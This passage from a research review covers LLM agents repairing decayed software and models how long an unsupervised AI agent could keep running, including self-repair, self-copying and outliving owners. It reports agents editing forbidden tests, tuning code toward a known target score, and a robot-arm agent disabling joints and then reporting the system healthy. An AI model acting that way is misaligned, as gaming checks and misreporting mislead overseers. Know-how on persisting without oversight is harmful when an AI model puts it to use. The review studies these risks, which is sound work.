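Jin and colleagues let a language model change the program instead of its environment. Their system, MLEModernizer, works on Kaggle notebooks that once earned a score but no longer reproduce it on current software. It runs the notebook, then asks the model to speed up the code if it takes too long, fix any errors that stop it, or bring the score closer to the original if it runs but gets the wrong score. The system repeats this up to 16 times.

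The system tried to repair 8,210 notebooks and made 40.1% of them reproducible with GPT-5.2 and 44.9% with GPT-OSS-120b, which anyone can download. With GPT-5.2, only 16.2% succeeded after a single fix, so repeated attempts more than doubled the success rate. The sample excluded notebooks that timed out at the start and 428 very long ones, which might have been harder to repair.

Repairs were cheap. GPT-5.2 cost an average of $0.65 per notebook, or about $1.60 per successful repair, including the cost of failed attempts. GPT-OSS-120b cost less than a cent per notebook.

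One success was the XGBoost notebook described earlier. The model renumbered the class labels to start at 0, and the notebook then scored 0.938, close enough to its original 0.875 to count as reproduced.

But a notebook can reach its old score without doing what it used to do. Two people compared a sample of notebooks before and after the changes and judged 71.5% of GPT-5.2's versions functionally equivalent to the originals, compared with 52.7% for GPT-OSS-120b. If those shares apply to the notebooks that passed, GPT-5.2 properly repaired about 29% of the 8,210 notebooks and GPT-OSS-120b about 24%, even though more of GPT-OSS-120b's notebooks passed. This estimate is rough because the sample may include notebooks that still failed.

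Nearly half of the mismatches came from attempts to adjust the score. The model had access to the target score and could make small changes to the notebook's settings until it reached that score. With GPT-5.2, about 39% of the successes came immediately after such an adjustment. Some of those notebooks may not have been broken, since the researchers had to grade them on different data from Kaggle's.

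Most of the errors that remained after repair were about a missing attribute, like the one about `append`. GPT-5.2 reduced these from 19,923 to 3,265. It may have known the replacement for a well-known function like `append` but been less familiar with others. Undefined names were the most common error before repair, and GPT-5.2 reduced them from 51,772 to 498. Many of the original errors were probably caused by earlier ones, because the system kept running a notebook after one of its cells had failed.

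### Broken dependency updates

Repair tools are now often tested on cases from BUMP, a collection of 571 Java updates from 153 projects. Each update changes one dependency's version and breaks the build. According to *VulnBump* (2026), which presents a newer benchmark, BUMP doesn't define how to score a repair. Later projects therefore use different parts of the collection and their own measures of success.

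Scores on other sets of breaking updates vary widely. In *DepRepair* (2026), the coding agent Codex repaired 87.4% of 95 cases and Claude Code repaired 81.1%. GPT-5.5 repaired 82.1% even without an agent's tools. But in *Update from Hell* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026), the best of ten combinations of model and agent software solved only 100 of 203 tasks (49.3%). That combination also used GPT-5.5, so the difference probably comes more from the tasks than from the model.

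Luo and his co-authors drew their tasks from updates that an automated tool had proposed but a person had to finish. In one, a JavaScript project moved from version 8 to version 10 of glob, a library for finding files, and the project's calls to `glob.sync` had to become calls to `globSync`. The researchers told an agent to update the old project and gave it an hour to change the dependency and all the affected code. They then ran tests that the agent hadn't seen. Before accepting a task, they had checked that these tests failed without the human repair and passed with it.

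This collection contains only updates that someone had to fix, so an agent's success rate on ordinary updates should be higher. The 49.3% is closer to the chance of fixing an update already known to need code changes.

The software used to run the model affected the results as much as the model did. GPT-5.5 solved 100 tasks in Copilot CLI but 70 in Claude Code, while Claude Opus 4.8 solved between 79 and 88, depending on the software. Agents commonly failed by updating some of the affected files and missing others. When Luo and colleagues instructed the best combination of model and software to consult migration guides, update the whole project and test the changes, its score rose by 15%, to about 57% of tasks.

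But more documentation doesn't always help. In the *DepRepair* trial, giving agents the library's raw list of changes reduced Codex's score from 87.4% to 73.7% and Claude Code's from 81.1% to 57.9%, perhaps because the relevant line was hard to find among many irrelevant ones.

An agent can also break an update that would otherwise have worked. *VulnBump* cites results from REQBench, a set of Python upgrades. Language models solved 11% to 24% of the 406 cases in which an ordinary upgrade crashed, but failed on 9% to 13% of the cases that the ordinary installer handled. An unsupervised agent would therefore do better to try the ordinary upgrade first and intervene only if it fails.

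An agent has to notice a failure before it can repair it. *BreakGuard* (2026) describes a tool that has a language model write tests meant to pass before an update and fail after it. According to *VulnBump*, these tests detected at most 30.3% of the breaking updates, and nearly all the failures they detected were crashes rather than changes in behaviour. Experienced companies can miss failures too. Luo and colleagues mention a September 2026 report from Spotify about an automated upgrade that passed its checks and then failed for users.

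### Whole projects on modern software

*RepoRescue* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the trial closest to the situation of an abandoned program, moved old projects to current software. It used 193 Python and 122 Java projects that passed their own tests in an environment from their time but failed them in a modern one. All the Java projects and 47 of the Python ones were unmaintained. The other 146 Python projects were old versions of active projects, from just before their maintainers fixed a compatibility problem.

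The agents could edit only the projects' source code. They weren't allowed to install packages, change the listed dependencies or edit the tests. A project counted as restored if none of its tests failed and about as many tests passed as before.

Five combinations of model and agent software restored between 36.8% and 51.8% of the Python projects. But the four that ran in Claude Code sometimes edited the failing tests, which their instructions forbade. When the researchers undid those edits, the four scores fell to between 19.7% and 24.4%. The fifth combination, GPT-5.2 in Codex, still restored 49.7%.

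The scores were lower partly because the agents took the shortcut of editing the tests when they could. When the researchers blocked these edits from the start, Kimi K2.5, one of the four models, restored 41.5% of the projects. An unsupervised agent could take the same shortcut, so the checks on its repairs need to be where it can't edit them.

A repaired program can pass its tests without the agent cheating and still not work. Lin and colleagues tried realistic tasks with 34 unmaintained Python projects that passed their tests after a repair, and 22 worked. Of those 22, only 12 also had no bugs turn up in a further search and had a patch that addressed the original problem. PyCG, a tool that maps the function calls in a program, could pass its old tests while the main feature that other programs use still failed.

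Conventional tools that apply fixed rewriting rules did much worse than language models, which still left half the projects broken. A tool called pyupgrade restored 14.5% of the Python projects, and OpenRewrite restored 2.5% of the Java ones.

Relay's agents could change only the environment, while these agents could change only the source code. An agent maintaining a real program could do both, for example by installing an older package when that is easier than rewriting the code, so it might repair more than either trial suggests.

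### Setting up an environment from nothing

If a machine fails or someone replaces it, an agent has to reinstall everything. Environment setup benchmarks test this skill, though their projects are not necessarily old or broken.

In one trial cited by *Environment-in-the-Loop* (2026), a system called ExecutionAgent correctly set up 33 of 50 projects in five programming languages. *EnvPilot* (2026) points out that this trial didn't specify which version of each project to use, so its results change as the projects do. EnvPilot's benchmark specifies the version for each of its 112 tasks and requires the agent to run at least one of the project's test suites.

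Another benchmark, EnvBench, checks whether the installation commands finish without an error and whether an automatic inspection of the code finds problems. It doesn't run tests, so software that still doesn't work might well pass.

*SetupX* (2026) took 100 Python projects from EnvBench's pool of 329 and rated 19 as highly difficult. After several attempts, an agent still failed to set up one of these, acme, which can use the machine-learning libraries TensorFlow and JAX but only in particular versions. Graphics drivers may make such projects harder still. *DeployBench* (2026) notes that an earlier benchmark for research code, ResearchEnvBench, supplies containers with the drivers already installed and covers only recent AI projects. ResearchEnvBench therefore doesn't test the PyTorch user's driver problem or old code.

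### Repairs on a running system

*Octopus Protocol* (Simeon, Wei and Fan, 2026) describes repairs made in use rather than in a benchmark. In this system, a coding agent finds the devices attached to a computer, such as a camera or a robot arm, and writes software that lets other AI agents control them. The coding agent then checks the logs at regular intervals and repairs what it can.

On one computer, the agent had installed OpenCV, a library for working with images, but every camera function failed because the library had no attribute "VideoCapture". The agent found the error on its first check and suspected a conflict between OpenCV's full version and its "headless" version, which has no display functions. It reinstalled the headless version and restarted the server, and the camera worked 58 seconds after the agent had detected the fault, without any human help.

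This fault was there from the start, so repairing it doesn't count as fixing decay. But the same kind of fault stopped the bookkeeper's program, where a package installed without an error but lacked a function the program needed.

Simeon and his co-authors recorded 33 repair episodes. In 14 of them, the agent had instructions for the type of fault, such as a missing package, a crashed server or a broken function. The paper reports good outcomes for these 14 episodes. Because nobody introduced faults on purpose, the number the agent missed is unknown, and the episodes don't give a success rate.

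The other 19 episodes came from one run in which the agent looked after a robot arm for 11 hours and 17 minutes. One motor was getting warm, and the agent sensibly limited its force. Over the next two and a half hours, it kept tightening the limits and never relaxed them. Its diagnosis grew from one hot joint to broken gears, tiny fractures and a fire risk, although the arm's sensors could measure only position, load, voltage and temperature. It finally disabled three joints. For the last 87 minutes, it reported that the system was healthy, because it had switched off every joint that could report a fault.

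Simeon and colleagues blame the agent's memory. After each check, the agent updated a written summary that it read at the next check, and nothing removed mistaken conclusions from the summary. They suggest making every claim in it cite a current sensor reading and expire unless new evidence supports it, but they haven't tested these changes.

### Repeated repair and self-repair

None of these trials followed one system through successive failures for months, and the robot arm's trouble appeared within hours. Nourry and Higo warn that a restored build may fail again as its outside dependencies change. The next repair would then start from code that an agent has already altered. In Jin and colleagues' trial, notebooks that went through all 16 rounds had a similarity of only about 0.43 to the original, where 1 means identical code. Nobody knows whether such code becomes harder to repair, or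 whether small mistakes build up and change what the program does.

The trials also provide little evidence on whether an agent can repair the software it runs on. In each trial, the agent worked on another program while its own software and the connection to its model were working. The Octopus agent repaired the server it had written, and it could edit some of its own instructions during the initial set-up, but its repair instructions didn't cover the program that launched it.

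*VIGIL* (Cruz, 2025) comes closer. It describes a system, also called VIGIL, that reads another agent's logs, diagnoses problems and proposes changes. During a test on an artificial agent that sent reminders, VIGIL's own diagnostic function failed because the program passed the same argument twice. VIGIL identified the faulty call, proposed two corrections and continued with a simpler diagnosis. A person then corrected the call by hand. The rest of VIGIL was still running, including the part that called the language model. If that part had failed, VIGIL could not have requested a repair from the model.

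## How long an unsupervised AI agent's stack would keep running

Suppose people stop maintaining an AI agent's software, nobody tries to shut the agent down, and automatic payments cover its bills. How long it keeps running then depends on how fast its stack decays and how much of the damage it can repair. Changes that affect all of a service's customers, such as a provider retiring a model, count as decay rather than as attempts to shut the agent down. The agent counts as running as long as it can call its model and act on the answers.

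### The parts of the stack

A language model only produces text. An ordinary program, the control program, turns that text into action by repeatedly sending the model a prompt, running the commands in its reply and sending back the results. The model and the control program both need a computer to run on, and most agents also use web services as tools.

*Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (Levy and Berger, 2026) describes agents that office workers build without engineers. Such an agent looks like a spreadsheet to its owner but behaves like "a live microservice dependent on a fragile, changing ecosystem". In the legal department of a large aerospace company, somebody asked how anyone would know if one of these agents stopped working correctly, and nobody could answer. The paper lists nine kinds of failure, including problems with the model,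 tools, stored documents, logins and schedules, but doesn't estimate how often each occurs.

The table assigns the main parts of an agent's stack to the four exposures.

| Part | Exposure | How it can fail with nobody touching it |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted language model | Remote service | The provider retires it or changes its behaviour |
| Language model on the agent's own machine | Left running, or restarted from a stored copy | Memory runs out, or the model won't load with a new driver |
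| Control program and its packages | Left running or restarted; rebuilt if somebody or something reinstalls it | The disk fills up, or a new package lacks a function |
| Web APIs that serve as tools | Remote service | The operator changes or withdraws them |
| Logins and certificates | Remote service | They expire |
| Memory files | Left running | They lose facts or mislead the model |
| Machine and operating system | Left running or restarted | A part wears out |

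How long an agent's stack keeps running depends heavily on where its model runs. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on the open internet for about 12 weeks. Five used hosted models from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, and one used a model on a local machine. Each of the five would stop when the provider retired its model, unless something switched it to another model first. The sixth faced no retirement date, but it needed hardware that could run a model.

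### Yearly failure rates

If a share S of a group still works after t years, the average failure rate is

λ = −ln(S)/t.

In the Docker study by Malka and colleagues, 72.4% of builds still worked after less than two years. The natural logarithm of 0.724 is −0.323, so the decay rate is at least 0.323/2, or about 0.16 a year, and the half-life is at most about 4.3 years. These are bounds because the calculation uses a full two years, and the same losses over a shorter time would mean faster decay.

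The next table converts the other usable results in the same way.

| What failed | Exposure | Failures per year | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docker builds | Rebuild | At least 0.16 | The sample favours self-contained builds |
| Dockerfiles rebuilt every week | Rebuild | 0.14 | Some failed builds later recovered |
| Java commits | Rebuild | 0.08 | Neighbouring commits tend to fail together |
| Kaggle notebooks | Rebuild | 0.21 to 0.33 | Assumes that all were four years old |
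| Java programs that take every release of one library | Rebuild | 0.24 | Combines samples taken ten years apart |
| Nix packages | Rebuild | 0.0001 | Relied on a cache that people maintain |
| Source code for Guix packages | Rebuild | 0.02 per source | A program may need many sources |
| Stored Docker images | Restart from a stored copy | At least 0.43 | Owners routinely delete such images |
| Web pages | Remote service | 0.05 to 0.17 | Few programs need these pages |
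| Taverna workflows | Remote service | 0.15 to 0.60 | Some may never have worked for other people |
| OpenAI models | Remote service | 0.63 to 0.75 | Mostly previews, and each retires on a set date |
| Programs left running | Left running | Unknown | Incident reports leave out programs that kept going |

These rates can't be combined into a single rate for an agent, because some rows describe whole programs and others a single file or service, and the rebuild rows don't apply to an agent that nobody reinstalls. The last row matters most for an agent left alone, but it has no number.

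The Nix row shows the danger of projecting a constant rate. Its implied half-life of more than 6,000 years assumes the Nix cache will last just as long. If the cache had even a 2% chance of closing each year, and the packages couldn't be rebuilt without it, the half-life would drop to about 34 years, and the nine packages that failed to rebuild would barely affect it. Several of those failures may not be due to the packages' age anyway, since Malka and colleagues suspect that newer versions of Nix hide more of the machine from a build than the 2017 version did.

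The Docker rate has a similar limit. Malka and colleagues warn that their percentages may not hold for other Dockerfiles, and that the same files would probably do worse if tested later. We can't tell from their data whether the yearly rate will rise or fall.

### A model with repair

An agent can repair a fault only if the fault leaves it running. If the machine dies or the control program won't start, the agent can't do anything about it. Let λ(core) be the rate of such faults. Let λ(rest) be the rate of all other faults that would end the agent's work if nobody fixed them, and let r be the share of these that the agent repairs. Fatal faults then arrive at the rate

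λ(fatal) = λ(core) + (1 − r)λ(rest).

Suppose λ(core) is 0.1 a year, or one such fault a decade on average, and λ(rest) is 2 a year, the total for ten outside services and packages that each cause 0.2 faults a year. If the agent repairs 45% of the other faults, λ(fatal) is 0.1 + 0.55 × 2, or 1.2 a year, and the half-life is about seven months. If it repairs 90%, λ(fatal) is 0.3 a year and the half-life is about 2.3 years.

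All these inputs are assumptions. The two values of r roughly match the repair trials, in which agents or language models fixed 40% to 50% of cases in several collections and almost 90% in the easiest one. No study has measured λ(core) or λ(rest) for an agent. The table shows how the half-life changes with other values.

| Share repaired (r) | Core 0.1, rest 2 | Core 0.1, rest 0.5 | Core 0.5, rest 2 | Core 0.02, rest 2 |
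|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 months | 14 months | 3 months | 4 months |
| 0.25 | 5 months | 18 months | 4 months | 5 months |
| 0.45 | 7 months | 22 months | 5 months | 7 months |
| 0.75 | 14 months | 3.1 years | 8 months | 16 months |
| 0.9 | 2.3 years | 4.6 years | 12 months | 3.2 years |
| 1 | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 17 months | 35 years |

Doubling r from 0.45 to 0.9 makes the half-life four times as long in the first column, because the share of faults left unrepaired falls from 55% to 10%. The core rate has little effect when an agent repairs little. With r at 0.25 and λ(rest) at 2, the half-life stays at four or five months even if the core rate varies 25-fold. If an agent repairs every fault outside the core, the half-life depends only on the core rate, and the same variation moves it from 17 months to 35 years. Estimates will therefore depend more on the core rate, which nobody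 has measured, as agents get better at repair.

The retirement of a hosted model doesn't fit a constant rate. Suppose an agent uses one named model that its provider will shut down in 16 months, and that other fatal faults occur at a rate of 0.3 a year. About 67% of such agents would still be running at the shutdown, and all of those would stop that day. Whether retirement belongs in λ(core) depends on whether the agent deals with it before or after the shutdown. During the notice period the agent still works and might handle the change like any other, but after the shutdown it has no model to repair anything with.

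### What the simple model leaves out

In the model, each repair has the same, independent chance of success, but many failures share a cause, as the OSS-Fuzz cases did. An agent that can fix one such failure can probably fix many of the others, and an agent that can't will keep failing.

The odds of repair also vary between projects. Among the 21 projects with at least 20 attempted cases in Nourry and Higo's OSS-Fuzz study, the share of cases that stayed broken ranged from 3% for harfbuzz, a text layout library, to 100% for four projects, including the network program envoy. These figures come from stored repair rules and plain retries, so they are only a rough guide to how agents would do.

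With such variation, a few agents can last for years even if the group's half-life is short. Suppose half of a group runs on software where r is 0.9 and the other half on software where r is 0. The group's half-life would be about nine months, instead of the seven months it would be if every agent had the average r of 0.45. The difference is larger after three years, when about 20% of the mixed group would still be running, compared with about 3% of the uniform group.

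Some faults clear without a repair, as about 12% of the OSS-Fuzz cases in the repair trial did. Of Nourry and Higo's successful repairs, 415 have a recorded last step. In 89 of these, that step was to retry an operation or refresh a package list or cache, which a timer could do. If 12% of the faults in λ(rest) cleared on their own, the half-life would rise from seven months to about eight. The real gain may be smaller, because the success rates from repair trials already include some faults that would have cleared anyway.

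A spare copy on another machine helps if the first machine fails, but both copies call the same services and lose them at the same time. In the seven-month example, adding a second copy whose core faults are independent of the first's would raise the half-life by only about two and a half weeks, because most of the fatal faults were in shared services. With r at 0.9, the half-life would rise from 2.3 years to 3.1. The gain is smaller if the copies also share a core fault, such as a counter that runs out on a fixed date.

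Bad repairs, by contrast, would shorten the half-life. In the trial that moved abandoned Python projects to modern software, about a third of the repaired projects that passed their own tests still failed at realistic tasks. If a third of an agent's repairs were bad in this way and each one eventually stopped the agent, r would drop from 0.9 to 0.6 and the half-life from 2.3 years to about nine months. That assumption is pessimistic, since many bad repairs would only make the agent's work worse.

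A fix can look like progress without repairing the software. For three kinds of fault, Nourry and Higo's system applied variations of the same fix, which uncovered a different error 575 times and never restored a build. An agent in that position could spend months on repairs that each seem to have worked.

Silent faults also keep r low. Levy and Berger consider faults such as an out-of-date document index, or a login that now gives access to fewer files, among the hardest because the agent still produces answers. They built a chatbot auditor to look for them, and it reached the expected finding in all six test scenarios, which they had written themselves. They point out that the auditor is exposed to the same changes in models and tools as the agents it inspects. An agent that audits itself would be exposed too.

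An agent may not need everything in its stack. If it could do without half of the parts behind λ(rest), that rate would fall from 2 to 1, and the seven-month half-life would become about 13 months. How many parts an agent can spare depends on its work. An agent that writes a blog can manage without an image service, but one that trades currencies needs a source of prices. An agent can also keep running after it has stopped doing its job, as the robot-arm agent did when it switched off every joint able to report a fault.

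### Decline in the agent's memory

An agent can also get worse while every part of its stack works. A language model doesn't remember earlier sessions, so the control program stores notes or records and feeds some of them back to the model. These notes and records can lose facts or keep outdated ones.

Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, built AgingBench, a benchmark to measure this. They generated long series of conversations in which people mention facts such as a budget or a diet, later change some of them, and also mention similar facts about other people. After every few sessions, they asked the agent questions with known answers. The main experiments compared ten memory systems over 50 sessions and separated four kinds of decline.

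An agent loses facts when it condenses its notes. With GPT-4o mini, a memory system that repeatedly rewrote a summary was missing 88% of the test facts by session 50.

Interference occurs when a fact is still in the store but a search returns similar entries instead. One simple system kept every conversation and searched them all, yet its accuracy on the stored facts fell by 37 percentage points between session 8 and session 50. It seldom reported that it had no answer, and increasingly gave a value that belonged to someone else.

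Revision errors are answers that used to be correct. After a fact changed, the same simple system gave the outdated value 57% of the time, and two others did so 87% of the time.

Replacing the model that maintains an agent's memory can make the agent lose stored facts. When Zhu and colleagues replaced that model at session 30, systems that stored records and searched them hardly changed. But one that kept rewriting its own notes ended up with 64 percentage points fewer of its stored facts than the same system without the replacement. An agent that switched to another model when its own was retired could therefore keep running but lose much of its stored information.

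A better model helps only with the steps it performs. When the model wrote its own notes, replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-6 Luna cut the share of lost facts from 76% to 9%. In the simple search system, the newer model did not change interference, because the search still failed to retrieve the right passage.

These results can't go into the table of yearly rates, because Zhu and colleagues measured decline per session. Fifty of their sessions contain about 122,000 tokens, which a busy agent might get through in days. The conversations are also artificial, and the agents couldn't check their memories against the world. But the questions may have been too easy, since accuracy fell further when the researchers replaced a direct question with a task that depended on the same fact, such as drafting an e-mail to "my gym".

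Memory decline seldom stops a program, so it doesn't belong in λ(core). It could still lower r over time, because an agent that forgets which packages it has already replaced is likely to make worse repairs. AgingBench doesn't test this, but the robot-arm agent went wrong in a related way because a summary kept its mistaken conclusions.

### Two readings of the evidence

Software decay may limit how long an unsupervised agent can keep running. Few writers seem to say this directly, but several describe agents that need a lot of upkeep. *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that agents lack the capacity for the sustained operation that a loss of human control would require. They fail at longer tasks, lose track of their progress and often can't adapt to unexpected obstacles. An agent would face such an obstacle if a service it relied on were retired.

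According to the same passage, this judgement may not last, because the length of tasks that agents can handle has doubled about every seven months since 2019.

OpenLife is the closest thing to a field trial, but its agents had a lot of help. Masumori and colleagues created accounts for them, repaired failures and made changes the agents asked for. A seventh agent applied changes to code and settings under human supervision. Early on, the agents woke every five minutes, and one spent most of its daily budget on waking up and going back to sleep until the researchers lengthened the interval. Login failures also accumulated, partly because websites are designed for human users who can answer a phone or solve a visual puzzle. An agent whose login expires may be unable to get a new one, even if it programs well.

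The agents also didn't earn enough to keep going. Each started with $600, and the researchers had to give them an allowance of $15 a day. The only income an agent earned on its own was $5, from a stranger who bought its book of essays. This is weak evidence about decay, because an agent with its bills paid wouldn't need to earn anything.

The trial was also short. Six agents over 12 weeks give at most 1.4 years of operation in total. At a fatal-fault rate of 2.2 a year, which is a half-life of about four months, there would still be about a 5% chance that all six ran without help or failure, so even that result couldn't have firmly ruled out such a rate. Because people repaired the failures and the number of failures isn't reported, the trial can't be used to estimate λ(rest) or r either.

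On the other reading, decay is a minor obstacle for an agent that is either frozen or good at repairs. In *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, Hu and Fangting (2026) imagine agents that outlive their owners on a blockchain, a shared record kept by thousands of independent computers. Such an agent "can only go bankrupt" and would start again whenever somebody topped up its account, even decades later. The paper is speculative design, built around an invented technical standard from 2035, and contains no measurements.

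Some details of Hu and Fangting's scenario also count against it. They accept that providers retire models, and that the agent's behaviour drifts when it changes models and modifies itself. They also say that it persists only while somebody keeps the blockchain running. The agent has no maintainer of its own, but many people maintain the systems it depends on. An agent that restarted after decades without money would need a model, services and software that still accepted its requests.

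*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) defines a type of agent that pays for its own computing and continues without human participation. The agent persists over long periods by treating individual machines as disposable. That would deal with worn-out hardware, which is part of λ(core). But the program has to start on each new machine, and perhaps reinstall its packages, so moving replaces the risk of hardware failure with the risk that one of these steps fails. Moving also doesn't help when a remote service has changed.

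Research on AI agents that copy themselves only partly addresses upkeep. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) defines autonomous replication as the ability to "independently create and maintain copies" of a model. Creating a copy and maintaining it are different skills. *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions a laboratory study in which a model copied what it took to be its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to new servers. This shows that the model could make a copy, but not that the copy would still work a year later.

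The two readings partly concern different agents. If an agent runs its own model on its own machine, never reinstalls anything and works only on local files, almost all of λ(rest) disappears. The agent's half-life then depends on λ(core) and would be about seven years at the assumed rate of 0.1. Some programs have run for years without a restart, which makes this plausible but can't confirm the number. But such an agent could do very little outside its machine, and each web service that made it more useful would add to λ(rest).

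For an agent that depends on outside services, the readings differ on r, the share of non-core faults it repairs. With λ(core) at 0.1 and λ(rest) at 2, r would have to be about 88% for a half-life of two years and about 98% for five. Agents have scored near 88% only on the easiest collection of broken updates. Under strict limits, single agents restored about half of one sample of old OSS-Fuzz builds and at most 28% of a harder sample. The agents in these trials also had a working model and control program, which an agent repairing its own stack can't count on.
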